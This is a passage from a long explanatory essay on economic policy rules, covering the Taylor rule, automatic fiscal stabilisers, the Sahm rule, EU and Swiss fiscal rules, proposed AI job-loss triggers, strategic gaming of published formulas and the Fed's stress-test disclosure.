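Taylor had partly blamed the housing bubble on the Fed holding rates below his rule in 2003–05. In 2015 Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman from 2006 to 2014, disputed that benchmark in *The Taylor Rule*, published by Brookings. He measured inflation by consumer prices without food and energy, the measure the Fed's committee watches most closely, and doubled the weight on the output gap. With these changes, the 2003–05 deviation disappeared. After the financial crisis, his version called for a rate well below zero, which the Fed could not set, so he thought it reasonable to hold rates near zero and buy bonds.

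The choice of output gap measure matters as much as the coefficients. Teryoshin noted that in 2011 the Congressional Budget Office put US output 5% below potential, while a standard statistical filter indicated that the economy had fully recovered. That difference changes the prescribed interest rate by 2.5 percentage points under the original Taylor rule and by 5 under Bernanke's version.

Economic models do not settle which formula to choose either. Cochrane and colleagues tested the rules the Fed publishes in a range of models. One of them, which sets the change in the interest rate from last quarter instead of its level, did very well in models where people look ahead but produced infinite swings in inflation and output in models where they look back. They also reported that the best coefficients in two widely used models were at opposite extremes, with a strong response to inflation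 in one and to output in the other. Simple formulas tend to hold up better across models than complicated ones, which is an argument against binding a central bank to an elaborate learned rule.

Bernanke concluded that monetary policy should be "systematic, not automatic". He added that he did not expect robots to replace the Fed's committee soon, and hoped they wouldn't.

In *Rules versus Discretion*, Kocherlakota (2017) argued that the Taylor rule had done harm even when it served only as advice. He had joined the Fed's rate-setting committee in October 2009, when unemployment was 10%. Transcripts released later show that in November the median member thought the right policy would bring unemployment down to 7% in three years, against a long-run rate of 5%, with inflation still below target. Only one member expected the economy to reach the committee's long-run goals in less than five years.

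Kocherlakota thinks the committee settled for so little because its goals closely followed the staff forecast. The staff assumed that the Fed would start raising rates roughly when the Taylor rule prescribed it, since the rule had matched the Fed's behaviour before the crisis. A rule that described past decisions was now guiding new ones in an economy it did not fit. He admits that at the time he favoured even less support for the economy than most of his colleagues. The committee was free to ignore the forecast, so the episode is better evidence of how much a formula can influence decisions than of what a binding rule would have done.

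He also set out when discretion is better in theory. Discretion lets a central bank respond to events that nobody could have written into a rule, such as a bank suddenly closing three investment funds. But the central bank may want more inflation than society does. With a squared loss, and if the central bank can fully offset the shocks it sees, the loss under discretion is the square of that bias, while the loss under a rule is the variance of the shocks the rule leaves out. Kocherlakota put the Fed's bias over the previous two decades at no more than 0.25 points, so discretion is better if the omitted shocks typically move inflation by more than that. In the worked example, where the bias is 2 points, the shocks would have to be eight times as large. He offered no advice on how to keep the bias small.

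Brookings' *On the merits of monetary policy rules* reports that Taylor responded quickly and critically. An AI system could change this argument, because a rule that takes in more data leaves out fewer shocks, though it would still leave out unprecedented events.

### 2021 and 2022

The inflation that followed the pandemic tested the Fed's discretion. The Fed had also promised in 2020 that it would let inflation run above 2% for a while after periods of low inflation.

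One of the rules the Fed publishes is a version of the Taylor rule that uses unemployment in place of the output gap:

i = r* + p + 0.5(p − 2) + (u* − u)

The "balanced-approach" rule doubles the last term. The table applies both rules to inflation (excluding food and energy) and unemployment as US agencies first published them. It sets the natural interest rate r* at 0.5% and the natural unemployment rate u* at 4%, in line with Fed officials' median long-run projections at the time.

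| Month | Inflation | Unemployment | Taylor rule | Balanced-approach rule | Fed's actual rate at month-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 3.5% | 5.9% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| December 2021 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 0.1% |
| June 2022 | 4.8% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| December 2022 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 6.6% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

In June 2021 the two rules prescribed different amounts of tightening because unemployment was still high. By December they prescribed the same rate, about 7 points above the Fed's. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022. Using Taylor's original natural rate of 2% would make every prescription 1.5 points higher.

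A rule adopted in 2020 would probably not have taken the rate to 7%. The table's rates are calculated from inflation that built up while actual rates were near zero. If the Fed had followed either rule from the spring of 2021, and people had expected it to, inflation would probably have been lower by December, and the rule would have prescribed a lower rate. Inflation also came down without a 7% rate. The Fed stopped at about 5.3% in 2023, and by that December inflation excluding food and energy was 2.9%, with unemployment still below 4%. Easing supply problems also helped to lower inflation.

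The artificial Fed described earlier, which recommended waiting in 2021, did worse than these fixed formulas. The formulas had no estimate of inflation's persistence to update, so they responded to the rise in inflation as they would have in 1993.

The 2020 promise probably made the delay worse. Brookings' *Rethinking Fed operations* (2026) describes it as a commitment too vague to constrain anyone. The Fed never explained how far above 2% inflation could go or for how long, and the pledge covered only shortfalls. The Fed dropped it in 2025. The commentary, which makes recommendations to Warsh's task forces, also opposes more ambitious commitments, such as a price-level target, because they depend on the public trusting a promise lasting decades.

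It recommends instead that the Fed publish in advance how it will respond when inflation is off target, keep that description up to date, and publish the track record of its estimates. Over three decades, real-time estimates of the output gap missed by 1.2 points on average and had the wrong sign in nearly one in five quarters. An average miss changes the interest rate prescribed by the Taylor rule by 0.6 points, and the rate prescribed by Bernanke's version by 1.2.

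This resembles what Mishkin's *Improving the Use of Discretion* calls constrained discretion, where a central bank keeps its freedom but behaves in a rule-like way. Publishing a response would make the Fed easier to predict, and easier to criticise when it departs from what it published. But, as the Brookings commentary acknowledges, describing how the Fed will respond does not commit it to responding that way. In the worked example, inflation settles at 2% even though people know the policymaker will choose 1 + pe/2.

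## What has the record of automatic fiscal rules shown?

Tax schedules and benefit formulas are laws that operate until a legislature changes them, whereas a central bank can depart from its published rule at the next meeting. Fiscal policy therefore offers a long record of rules that acted without a new decision. Some put money into the economy when incomes fall, while others cap government borrowing. The caps have the worse record, largely because the governments under them also compile the figures the caps depend on.

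### How much the stabilisers cushion

Dolls, Fuest and Peichl (2012), in *Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis*, used household survey data from 19 EU countries and the United States to estimate how much of a fall in income taxes and benefits absorb. They cut every household's gross income by the same percentage and recalculated its taxes and benefits under its country's law. The EU's systems absorbed 38% of the loss, so a household that lost €100 of gross income was on average €62 worse off. The American system absorbed 32%. When they instead simulated some people losing their jobs while everyone else's pay stayed the same, the shares were 47% in the EU and 34% in the US. The EU share rose more because European unemployment benefits replace more of a lost wage.

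The stabilisers protect spending less than income, because households with savings would have kept up much of their spending anyway. They prevented up to 30% of the fall in demand in the EU and up to 20% in the US. All these figures assume that people don't respond to the stabilisers by saving less beforehand or taking longer to find a job.

Governments can also override automatic stabilizers with new tax and spending decisions. Dolls, Fuest and colleagues, in *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*, later added these decisions to the measure. By this broader measure, the euro zone absorbed 48% of income shocks in 2008 but only 24% in 2011. In some of the countries that the crisis hit hardest, the share was negative in some years, meaning that tax rises and benefit cuts outweighed the stabilizers, which were still working, and made households' losses bigger.

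The effect on the whole economy is smaller than these percentages suggest. In *The Role of Automatic Stabilizers in the U.S. Business Cycle*, McKay and Reis (2016) built a model with rich and poor households, sticky prices and most of the main US stabilisers, and compared business cycles with and without them. In an earlier version, they concluded that the existing stabilisers had "barely had any effect on volatility". The stabilisers did very little through the usual mechanism, in which steadier disposable income leads to steadier demand.

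One reason is that households with savings, who do much of the spending, base it on their long-run income, which a lower tax bill in one bad year hardly changes. Another is that the central bank does less when stabilisers soften a slump. Suppose a slump would cut spending by 2% and the bank can offset half of that by lowering interest rates. If benefits prop up spending by 0.4%, the bank lowers rates by less, so output ends up only about 0.2% higher. Once rates are at zero and the bank can't cut them further, output ends up the full 0.4% higher. McKay and Reis found that stabilisers matter more when interest rates are stuck at zero, and that programmes which insure poor households, such as food stamps, had more potential than the income tax.

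### The cost in longer job searches

People who can draw unemployment benefits for longer tend to stay out of work longer. *The Impact of the Potential Duration of Unemployment Benefits on the Duration of Unemployment* (Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer, 1990) estimated that each extra week of available benefits lengthened the average recipient's unemployment by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks. At that rate, doubling the usual American limit from 26 weeks to 52 would add four or five weeks of unemployment per recipient.

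That estimate comes from comparing individual workers around 1980, and the effect on total unemployment could be smaller or larger. In a slump, a job that one person turns down usually goes to somebody else who wants it. But benefits may also force employers to offer higher wages, which may lead them to create fewer jobs. It is hard to tell which effect is larger because US law extends benefits in states where unemployment is high, so long benefits and high unemployment would go together even if benefits had no effect on unemployment.

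Hagedorn, Karahan and colleagues (2013), in *Unemployment Benefits and Unemployment in the Great Recession*, compared neighbouring counties in different states. They concluded that extended benefits accounted for most of the lasting rise in unemployment after 2008, mainly by discouraging job creation. Boone, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Unemployment Insurance Generosity and Aggregate Employment*, also compared neighbouring counties and found no significant effect on employment.

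In *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions*, Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis (2019) compared states that had the same true unemployment but different benefit lengths. The trigger for extra weeks uses the first estimates of a state's unemployment, which statisticians later revise, so some states got longer benefits only because of a measurement error. From these cases, they calculated that the extensions raised US unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points during a period when it peaked at 10%. This is the most convincing of the three designs, because the errors had nothing to do with the health of the state's economy. But it measures only effects within a state and would miss any that spread across the whole country.

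If the cost is that low, benefits should probably be more generous than their value to the unemployed alone would justify. In a follow-up paper, McKay and Reis estimated that counting the effect of benefits on business cycles raises the best replacement rate, the share of a former wage that benefits pay, by 13 percentage points, according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

### Benefits that extend themselves

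Ordinary unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs, and the US Extended Benefits programme, which dates from 1970, lengthens those payments when a statewide unemployment measure is high enough. In its basic form, a state adds 13 weeks of benefits when its insured unemployment rate (the share of covered workers drawing regular benefits) is at least 5% and at least 120% of its average in the same season of the previous two years.

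The second condition can end the extra weeks during a long slump, even if unemployment has not fallen. Suppose the insured rate jumps from 3% to 5.5% and stays there. In the first year it is 183% of the earlier average, and in the second year 129%. In the third year it is 100%, so the extra weeks stop. This nearly happened across the country after the 2007–09 recession, and in December 2010 Congress temporarily let states look back three years instead of two. Once the extra weeks stop, a state must also wait 13 weeks before they can restart. A 2025 bill would remove this requirement, according to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025).

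Because the trigger works badly, Congress has repeatedly voted to add emergency programmes, and voting causes delays. After the 2007–09 recession, expanded benefits lapsed because of disputes when unemployment was nearly 10% (Senator Bennet's office, 2024).

An earlier trigger could start extra weeks of benefits too soon, because unemployment usually peaks late. In the 2007–09 episode it peaked in October 2009, four months after the recession ended. Weeks added at the start of a recession would partly go to people who still have a fair chance of finding work, whereas the extensions that Congress passed late, in response to the 2001 and 2007–09 recessions, reached people when jobs were scarcer. Speed matters more for payments meant to support spending.

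### The Sahm rule and its signal in 2024

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Fed, designed a trigger for such payments. The Sahm rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the national unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the previous 12 months. It signalled each of the last five recessions within four or five months of its start, according to Conversable Economist's *Strengthening Automatic Stabilizers* (2019). By comparison, Congress passed its main stimulus act in February 2009, 14 months after the recession began.

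Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* proposed sending everyone a lump sum at the signal, at a total cost of 0.7% of GDP. Further payments would follow in later years only if unemployment had risen by at least 2 points. She relied on studies of the 2001 and 2008 tax rebates. The government could not send out all the money at once, so it ordered the payments by the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers. This let researchers compare people who had received the money with people still waiting, in the same economy. In 2008 households spent between 50% and 90% of the payment within three months, including on cars and other durable goods.

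Unlike those rebates, which were surprises, an automatic payment would be expected. Simple models imply that people who expect a payment adjust their spending in advance, so its arrival changes little. Sahm answered with evidence from Alaska's annual oil dividend and from a US tax credit for low earners. Households expect both payments and still spend more when the money arrives. This evidence is about the timing of spending, and doesn't show whether people would save less in good years if they could count on a cheque in bad ones, because a regular annual dividend isn't insurance against a recession.

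The rule soon proved a poor fit for the economy. In August 2024 the government reported that unemployment had risen from 4.1% to 4.3% in July. The three-month average was 4.13%, which was 0.53 points above a low of 3.6% and crossed the rule's threshold. Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, reported that Sahm herself did not think the economy was in a recession. Employ America's *Even If Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* cautioned that unemployment had still risen, by any indicator, in a way that historically went with recessions.

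Unemployment can rise because people lose jobs or because more people start looking for them. Suppose a country has a labour force of 100 million, of whom 4 million are unemployed. If a million newcomers arrive and 400,000 find work at once while 600,000 keep searching, the unemployment rate rises from 4% to about 4.55%. That is enough to trigger the Sahm rule, even though employment has grown and nobody has lost a job. Econbrowser's *Three Episodes of the Sahm Rule Triggered* (2024) found that nearly all of the rise in 2001 and 2008 came from a growing number of unemployed people. In 2024 labour force growth played an unusually large part, which Sahm linked to immigration and to workers returning after the pandemic.

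No recession followed. A false alarm is a better explanation than the Fed preventing a recession by acting on the warning. The Fed cut interest rates by half a point that September and by a full point in total by the end of the year, but unemployment had fallen to 4.2% in August, before the first cut, and rate cuts take many months to affect hiring. The Sahm gauge stood at zero in November 2026 and unemployment was 4.1%, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026).

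If Congress had adopted Sahm's fully automatic version, the government would have sent households about $200 billion in late 2024, while inflation was still above the Fed's target. She also proposed a version in which Congress agrees on the details in advance and votes when the signal comes. That version would probably have stopped the payment but also brought back the delays and disputes the trigger was meant to avoid.

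The half-point threshold was a reduced-form relationship fitted to only a handful of recessions. In *Has the Recession Started?*, Michaillat and Saez (2024) tried to improve on it by adding job vacancies. Their indicator is the smaller of the rise in the unemployment rate and the fall in the vacancy rate, so newcomers to the labour force cannot trigger it alone. A reading of 0.3 points means a recession may have started, and 0.8 means it certainly has. The indicator detects past recessions sooner than the Sahm rule does. With data for August 2024, it implied a 48% chance that the US was in recession. Vacancies were then falling from the extraordinarily high levels of 2022, a situation unlike any earlier recession in the sample.

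No payment depended on either indicator, so neither error came from people adapting to a rule. The economy changed for other reasons, and a threshold that had fitted half a century of data was wrong the first time unemployment rose from a different cause.

### Limits on deficits

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set limits for European Union governments of 3% of GDP on annual deficits and 60% of GDP on debt. The two limits are consistent if the economy grows by 5% a year in cash terms, because a steady 3% deficit then brings debt to about 3/0.05 = 60% of GDP. At 3% growth, the same deficit brings debt to about 100%. The limits therefore depend on an assumption about growth that can go out of date, as the constant in the Taylor rule can.

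Countries that wanted to join the euro had to meet the deficit limit in 1997. France took over the future pensions of France Télécom's staff that year, and the company paid the state 37.5 billion francs in return, close to half a percent of GDP. The payment counted as revenue, the pensions did not yet count as spending, and France reported a deficit of 3.0% of GDP. Italy levied a special "tax for Europe" and later refunded part of it.

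Such moves leave a trace, because of an accounting identity:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment

The last term covers everything that changes debt without counting towards the deficit, and much of it, such as the effect of exchange-rate changes, involves no manipulation. But suppose a government borrows 4% of GDP and gives a quarter of it to a loss-making state railway. If it records the money as a subsidy, the deficit is 4%. If it records the money as a purchase of shares in the railway, the deficit is 3%. Debt rises by 4% of GDP either way.

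Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff (2006) found in *What Do Deficits Tell Us About Debt?* that the EU's fiscal rules had led governments to substitute stock-flow adjustments for deficits. The substitution was strongest for the part of the deficit that a recession causes, which comes largely from the automatic stabilisers. A government that starts with a deficit of 2.5% will exceed the 3% limit in a fairly mild downturn if it lets tax revenue fall and benefits rise. It must then cut spending in a slump, break the rule or use accounting to move borrowing out of the reported deficit. Many governments cut spending after 2010, which is part of the reason the euro zone's cushion halved, although pressure from bond markets also forced the weakest countries to cut.

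Governments could also get around the limit with forecasts, by predicting that a deficit above it would soon fall below it. Jeffrey Frankel and Jesse Schreger compared official forecasts with actual results in *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013). Governments were generally too optimistic, especially in booms. Euro-zone governments were most optimistic when their deficits were above 3% when they made the forecast, and the rapid improvement they kept predicting did not come. The bias was smaller in countries where an independent institution produced the forecasts.

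Weak enforcement gave governments little reason to change. In November 2003 EU finance ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany, and in 2005 they loosened the rules. The EU has since fined Spain and Austria over misreported regional figures, but it has never fined a country for its deficit. A 2024 reform moved the main test to a path for government spending that leaves out interest and the cyclical part of unemployment benefits, so a country no longer fails it just because its stabilisers are working. Within a year more than a dozen countries had asked to exempt extra defence spending from the limits.

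### The Swiss debt brake

Switzerland's voters approved a different kind of rule in 2001 by a majority of about 85%, and it took effect for the federal budget in 2003. It limits spending:

spending ceiling = revenue × (trend output / actual output)

With revenue of 80 billion francs, the government may spend about 81.6 billion when output is 2% below trend, but only about 78.4 billion when output is 2% above it. Over a full cycle the deficits and surpluses should roughly cancel out, and the automatic stabilisers can operate without breaching the rule.

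The more unusual part comes after the year ends, when officials recalculate the ceiling with the actual figures and book any difference from actual spending to a compensation account. If a finance minister forecasts revenue of 82 billion to justify spending that much, and only 80 billion arrives with output on trend, the account records a shortfall of 2 billion that later budgets must make up. If the shortfall passes 6% of annual spending, the government has three years to bring it back below that level. An optimistic forecast can therefore only delay the correction, whereas under the EU's rule it often let governments avoid it.

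Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to less than 100 billion in 2019. Christoph Pfeil and Lars Feld, in *Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?*, compared Switzerland with a weighted mix of other countries that had resembled it before 2003. They estimated that the rule improved the budget balance by about 3 points of GDP on average up to 2007. That is a large effect for such a small central government. Part of it may reflect voters who already wanted lower debt, as the size of the majority suggests. The rule was also stricter in practice than its text required. Ministries regularly spent less than their budgets allowed, so debt fell even though the formula was designed only to stabilise it. During the pandemic parliament used a clause for extraordinary spending, which needs a special majority, and debt rose again.

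Germany adopted a debt brake in 2009, also with an account for past errors, but the results were less tidy. The federal government moved €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing rights into a climate fund so that the spending would fall outside later limits. The Constitutional Court struck this down in November 2023, which forced politicians to change the rule openly. In March 2025 parliament exempted most defence spending from the rule and approved a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure. Even with a good formula, when a country wants to spend more, pressure on the rule builds until politicians find a gap or rewrite it.

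Chile handled the forecasting problem by having panels of independent experts estimate the long-run price of copper and trend output, on which its budget rule depends. Frankel found in an earlier paper that Chile's official forecasts, unlike those of most countries he studied, were not overly optimistic, even in booms.

In most of the rules with better records, a small change in a reported number has a small effect. Income tax falls in proportion to income, and each franc of Swiss overspending adds one franc to the account. Under the EU's deficit limit, reporting 3.1% instead of 2.9% could start a formal procedure, so governments could gain a lot from a little reclassification. The American benefit triggers and the Sahm rule also have sharp thresholds, but the people who would gain from crossing them cannot change a state's or a nation's unemployment rate. Those rules failed because they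 were badly fitted, which a government can fix more easily than a figure its own finance ministry wants to distort.

### Triggers for job losses from AI

Since early 2026, American politicians and AI companies have proposed new triggers in case AI destroys jobs quickly. In February, Senator Brian Schatz was working on a bill under which unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters would set off an automatic response across the federal government, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October that would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, according to Blake's *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026). The national rate has been that high in only four episodes since the Second World War, though individual states reach it more often.

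Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would tie a tax on large AI companies to the unemployment rate. When unemployment is 5% or less, companies would pay 2% of the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of text that AI models process) or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. The rates would rise with unemployment, as Osmonbekov (2026) explains in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, and the money would pay for public jobs in construction and care. In an interview quoted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that taxing the higher of two measures keeps companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token. Companies can't manipulate the trigger either, since none of them controls the national unemployment rate. But the tax would rise whatever the cause of unemployment, so a housing crash like that of 2008 would raise it as much as a wave of automation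 would.

AI companies also favour triggers. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption from AI passes defined thresholds. Anthropic (2026) sorts its proposals into tiers for unemployment of roughly 5%, roughly 10%, and above any past peak. It would use the unemployment rate as the main trigger because it is familiar and regularly measured, and would also watch wages, participation and labour's share of national income. It notes that a temporary shock and a lasting fall in the demand for workers need different remedies. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* objects to relying on unemployment insurance for a similar reason, since Congress designed it for temporary job loss.

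Others would avoid special AI programmes. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* proposes strengthening the general stabilisers, since nobody knows which workers AI will displace. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) likewise favours policies that work across many scenarios.

An unemployment trigger can fail in the opposite way from 2024 if displaced workers give up looking, because the official rate counts only people who are searching for work. Suppose again that the labour force is 100 million and unemployment is 4.1%, and that AI eliminates 3 million jobs. If everyone who loses a job keeps searching, unemployment rises to 7.1% and passes Schatz's threshold. If 2 million of them stop searching, it rises to only 5.2%, which triggers neither his bill nor Wyden's.

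## What happens when people can profit by altering what the rule measures?

Gaming means changing what a rule measures to get a more favourable decision, without changing what the rule's designers care about. British banks gamed the corset by moving lending outside sterling M3, and France gamed the EU's deficit limit by counting France Télécom's pension payment as revenue. As more people do this, the measure becomes a worse guide to what the designers wanted to know.

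A real change in behaviour can produce the same figure as a false report. Suppose a family loses a benefit once its income passes $2,000 a month. One mother turns down extra shifts and earns $1,900. Another works the shifts, earns $2,400 and leaves $500 of it off the form. The agency records $1,900 for both, but only the second record is wrong. If many families copy the second mother, those reporting $1,900 will have higher true incomes, on average, than families reporting that amount in the data behind the benefit formula. Withdrawing the benefit gradually would give the first mother a reason to take the shifts, but the agency would need better records of what employers pay to catch the second.

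The designers of a rule want some changes in behaviour, such as a child attending school more often because a grant depends on it. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in 2020 that nobody can reliably design a rule that encourages improvement without knowing which of the measured features cause the outcome. Paying for attendance raises learning only if attendance causes learning, and a statistical pattern in past data cannot show that it does.

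### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes gaming as a two-move contest. A "Jury" designs a rule for sorting people, and a "Contestant" who knows the rule may alter his features before the Jury applies it. The Jury wants the decision that would be right for the Contestant's original features. The Contestant alters his features whenever the better decision is worth more to him than the cost of altering them.

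Suppose an agency wants to give aid worth $100 to households whose true poverty score is 40 or less, where a lower score means a poorer household. Lowering the reported score costs a household $5 a point in trouble and risk, so it will lower its score by up to 20 points to get the aid. If the agency publishes a cut-off of 40, households with true scores up to 60 will get the aid. If it publishes a cut-off of 20, households with true scores between 20 and 40 will lower their reported scores to qualify, but those above 40 won't, because doing so would cost them more than $100.

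The lower cut-off produces the right decisions when households game their scores, but a household at 30 must now spend $50 on gaming to get aid the agency always wanted it to have, and it gets nothing if it refuses to lie. The method also depends on everyone facing the same cost. Households that can shift their scores for $2.50 a point will move up to 40 points, so those with true scores up to 60 get in again, and no single cut-off suits both them and the households with higher costs.

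Hardt and colleagues found a fast way to compute nearly the best rule when costs have a simple form, as they do here. They also showed that, for costs in general, there is probably no fast way to find the best rule. Anagnostides and colleagues have since proved that there is probably no fast way even to find a rule that no small change would improve.

When a rule uses several measures, its designer can rely more on the ones that are harder to fake. Suppose an agency pays $10 for each point of assessed need and has two measures of need. Reported income has an average squared error of 4. Electricity use, read from the utility's meters, has an average squared error of 12, but households cannot fake it. If no household reacts to the rule, the most accurate mix gives income a weight of 0.75 and electricity use a weight of 0.25.

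Suppose that half the households know how to understate their income, and that understating it by d points costs a household 0.625d² dollars. They stop at 8 points times the weight on income, because going further would cost more than it brings in. The agency can subtract the average shift from everyone's score, but it cannot tell which households understated their income.

| Rule | Weight on income | Shift by households that game | Average squared error |
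|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to old data, before anyone reacts | 0.75 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Same rule once people react | 0.75 | 6 points | 8.1 |
| Refitted until it settles | 0.57 | 4.5 points | 5.2 |
| Fitted with gaming allowed for | 0.50 | 4 points | 5.0 |
| Electricity only | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |

The best rule gives income less weight than its accuracy alone would justify, because income is easy to fake. It still uses income, since a measure that some people fake still contains information. Refitting settles on a weight of 0.57, close to the best weight of 0.50, but only after a first round with an error of 8.1. In performative prediction, the 0.57 weight is called stable and the 0.50 weight optimal. Allowing for gaming increases the error if no one games the rule, from 3.0 to 4.0 with the 0.50 weight.

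Gaming does lasting damage in this example only because some households understate their income more than others. If they all understated it by the same amount, subtracting the average would completely undo the effect.

### Poverty scores in Colombia

In the early 1990s Colombia began a census of its poor to decide who should receive social programmes. Interviewers recorded the condition of each dwelling and other facts about the household, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 to 100. In towns, households with a score of 47 or less could qualify for programmes such as subsidised health insurance.

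Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, tracked the distribution of these scores over time. Poverty varies smoothly across households, so about as many should score just above the eligibility line as just below it. At first the only sign of manipulation was that some local politicians timed the interviews around elections. Then, when local officials received the formula, a sharp drop in the number of scores appeared exactly at the line. The drop was larger where mayoral races were closer.

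The programmes were already valuable before the formula became known, so officials had apparently lacked only the knowledge of which answers mattered. Other things were changing in Colombia at the time, but it is hard to think of one that would reduce the number of scores just above the eligibility line and nowhere else. The link with close elections suggests that politicians were seeking votes and that households hiding their possessions were not the main problem. A designer who had worked out how hard it would be for a family to hide a refrigerator would have missed this risk, because an official can change the answer on a form with almost no effort.

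### Phone records in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya base lending decisions partly on how applicants use their phones, which applicants can change. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a formula that allows for such changes, using a field experiment in Kenya with more than a thousand people. Their app recorded phone use much as a lender's would, and they asked participants about their incomes and other circumstances.

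The researchers first measured how hard it was to game different behaviours. They offered participants money to change randomly chosen behaviours and recorded how much each behaviour changed in response. People found it easier to change what they controlled themselves, such as the texts they sent, than what depended on others, such as the calls they received.

The researchers then paid participants according to formulas designed to predict, for example, whether someone had a high income. Some participants faced a formula fitted in the standard way, and others faced one that used the measured costs to put less weight on easily changed behaviour, as in the income and electricity example. The researchers also varied how much they told people about the formula. When people knew how it worked, the formula that allowed for gaming predicted more accurately than the standard one.

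This experiment is the best evidence that a designer can publish a formula and keep it useful. The researchers chose the payments at random, so they could separate people's reactions to the payments from other changes. But the payments were small and short-lived, whereas a family that depends on a benefit has years to find the easiest way to keep it. The estimates of how hard each behaviour is to fake can also go out of date. Someone could write an app that sends the texts, or ask an AI assistant to send them, and a behaviour that was hard to fake last year would then take almost no effort.

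### Policy that reads market prices

Prices in large markets are harder to manipulate than many other inputs because moving them is expensive. Prices in the small markets that some cryptocurrency lending software uses are cheaper to move. But even when nobody manipulates a price, it can become uninformative, because traders set it partly by guessing what policy will do.

In 1997 Ben Bernanke, then an academic, and Michael Woodford studied a central bank that steers by private forecasts of inflation. Suppose the target is 2%, and forecasters learn of a shock that would add 1 point to next year's inflation. Each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point, and the bank raises its rate by k points for each point the forecast is above 2%. The forecasters know this and allow for it, so their forecast exceeds the target by

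1/(1 + 0.5k)

With k = 2, the forecast is half a point above target and the bank raises its rate by 1 point. With k = 18, the forecast is only 0.1 points above target and the bank raises its rate by 1.8 points. The better the bank controls inflation, the smaller the signal it has to respond to. With k = 18, an error of 0.1 points in the survey of forecasters would move the rate by as much as the whole shock did. If the bank somehow offset shocks completely, the forecast would always be 2%, so the bank would have nothing to respond to and forecasters would have little reason to keep studying shocks. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank ultimately has to rely on its own explicit structural model.

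Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott found a similar problem when a supervisor uses a bank's share price to decide whether to step in. Suppose the supervisor wants to help any bank worth less than $50 a share, and her help adds $20 a share. A bank worth $40 will trade at $60 if traders expect her to help. But a healthy bank worth $60 also trades at $60, so she cannot tell them apart by price. If she stays out, the weak bank's shares are worth only $40. At that price she would step in, which would make them worth $60 again. No price for the weak bank is consistent with both her rule and what traders expect.

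She could solve this problem with information of her own. If her examiners can value a bank to within $9 either way, she can tell a $40 bank from a $60 one, and the price then gives her a more precise value. In a later paper, Bond and Goldstein studied why traders gather information. They concluded that a government can do better by committing to rely on prices less than it will want to once it sees them, because heavy reliance can weaken traders' incentive to trade on what they know. This is another case of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described.

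### The dispute over the Fed's stress tests

Since the financial crisis the Fed has tested how large banks would fare in a severe recession. It feeds a hypothetical recession and each bank's data into 21 linked models, which project the bank's capital over nine quarters. Capital is the funding from shareholders that absorbs losses. If a bank's capital is projected to fall from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 9.5% at the worst point, and the bank plans to pay dividends worth 0.5%, it must hold an extra buffer of 3%. The test has set buffers this way since 2020, so it is an automated policy rule, and a great deal of money depends on its results.

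For years the Fed published its bank stress test results but only part of the method. In 2019 it added some equations, lists of key variables and projected loss rates for hypothetical loans, but withheld the full models. The Fed wrote in the Federal Register (2019) that banks could use the full details to change their results "without actually changing the risks they face". Banks might also buy the same assets, or copy the Fed's models and stop looking for their own risks, which the Fed called a "model monoculture".

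Suppose the models project losses of 8% on one kind of loan and 4% on another, but both would actually lose 6%. If banks hold equal amounts of each, the projection for the whole system is right. But banks that can read the models have a reason to switch to the second kind. If they all do, the projected loss falls to 4% and the buffers shrink, while the true loss is still 6%. The true loss could be larger, because every big bank would now depend on the same borrowers.

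Banks objected that the Fed's stress test was unfair, and Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agreed. She complained that the Fed revealed too little about the test, that results varied unreasonably from year to year, and that banks had no real way to appeal (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Bank groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the Fed was breaking administrative law and denying them due process, according to Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*. The Fed had already announced that it would propose changes.

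In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its supervisory stress test models in full and proposed to do so every year, with public comment on scenarios and on important model changes. Its *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) argued that outsiders would find mistakes, and that banks that could predict their capital requirements would plan better and perhaps lend more. The Federal Reserve accepted that banks could arrange their assets to suit the models, but judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

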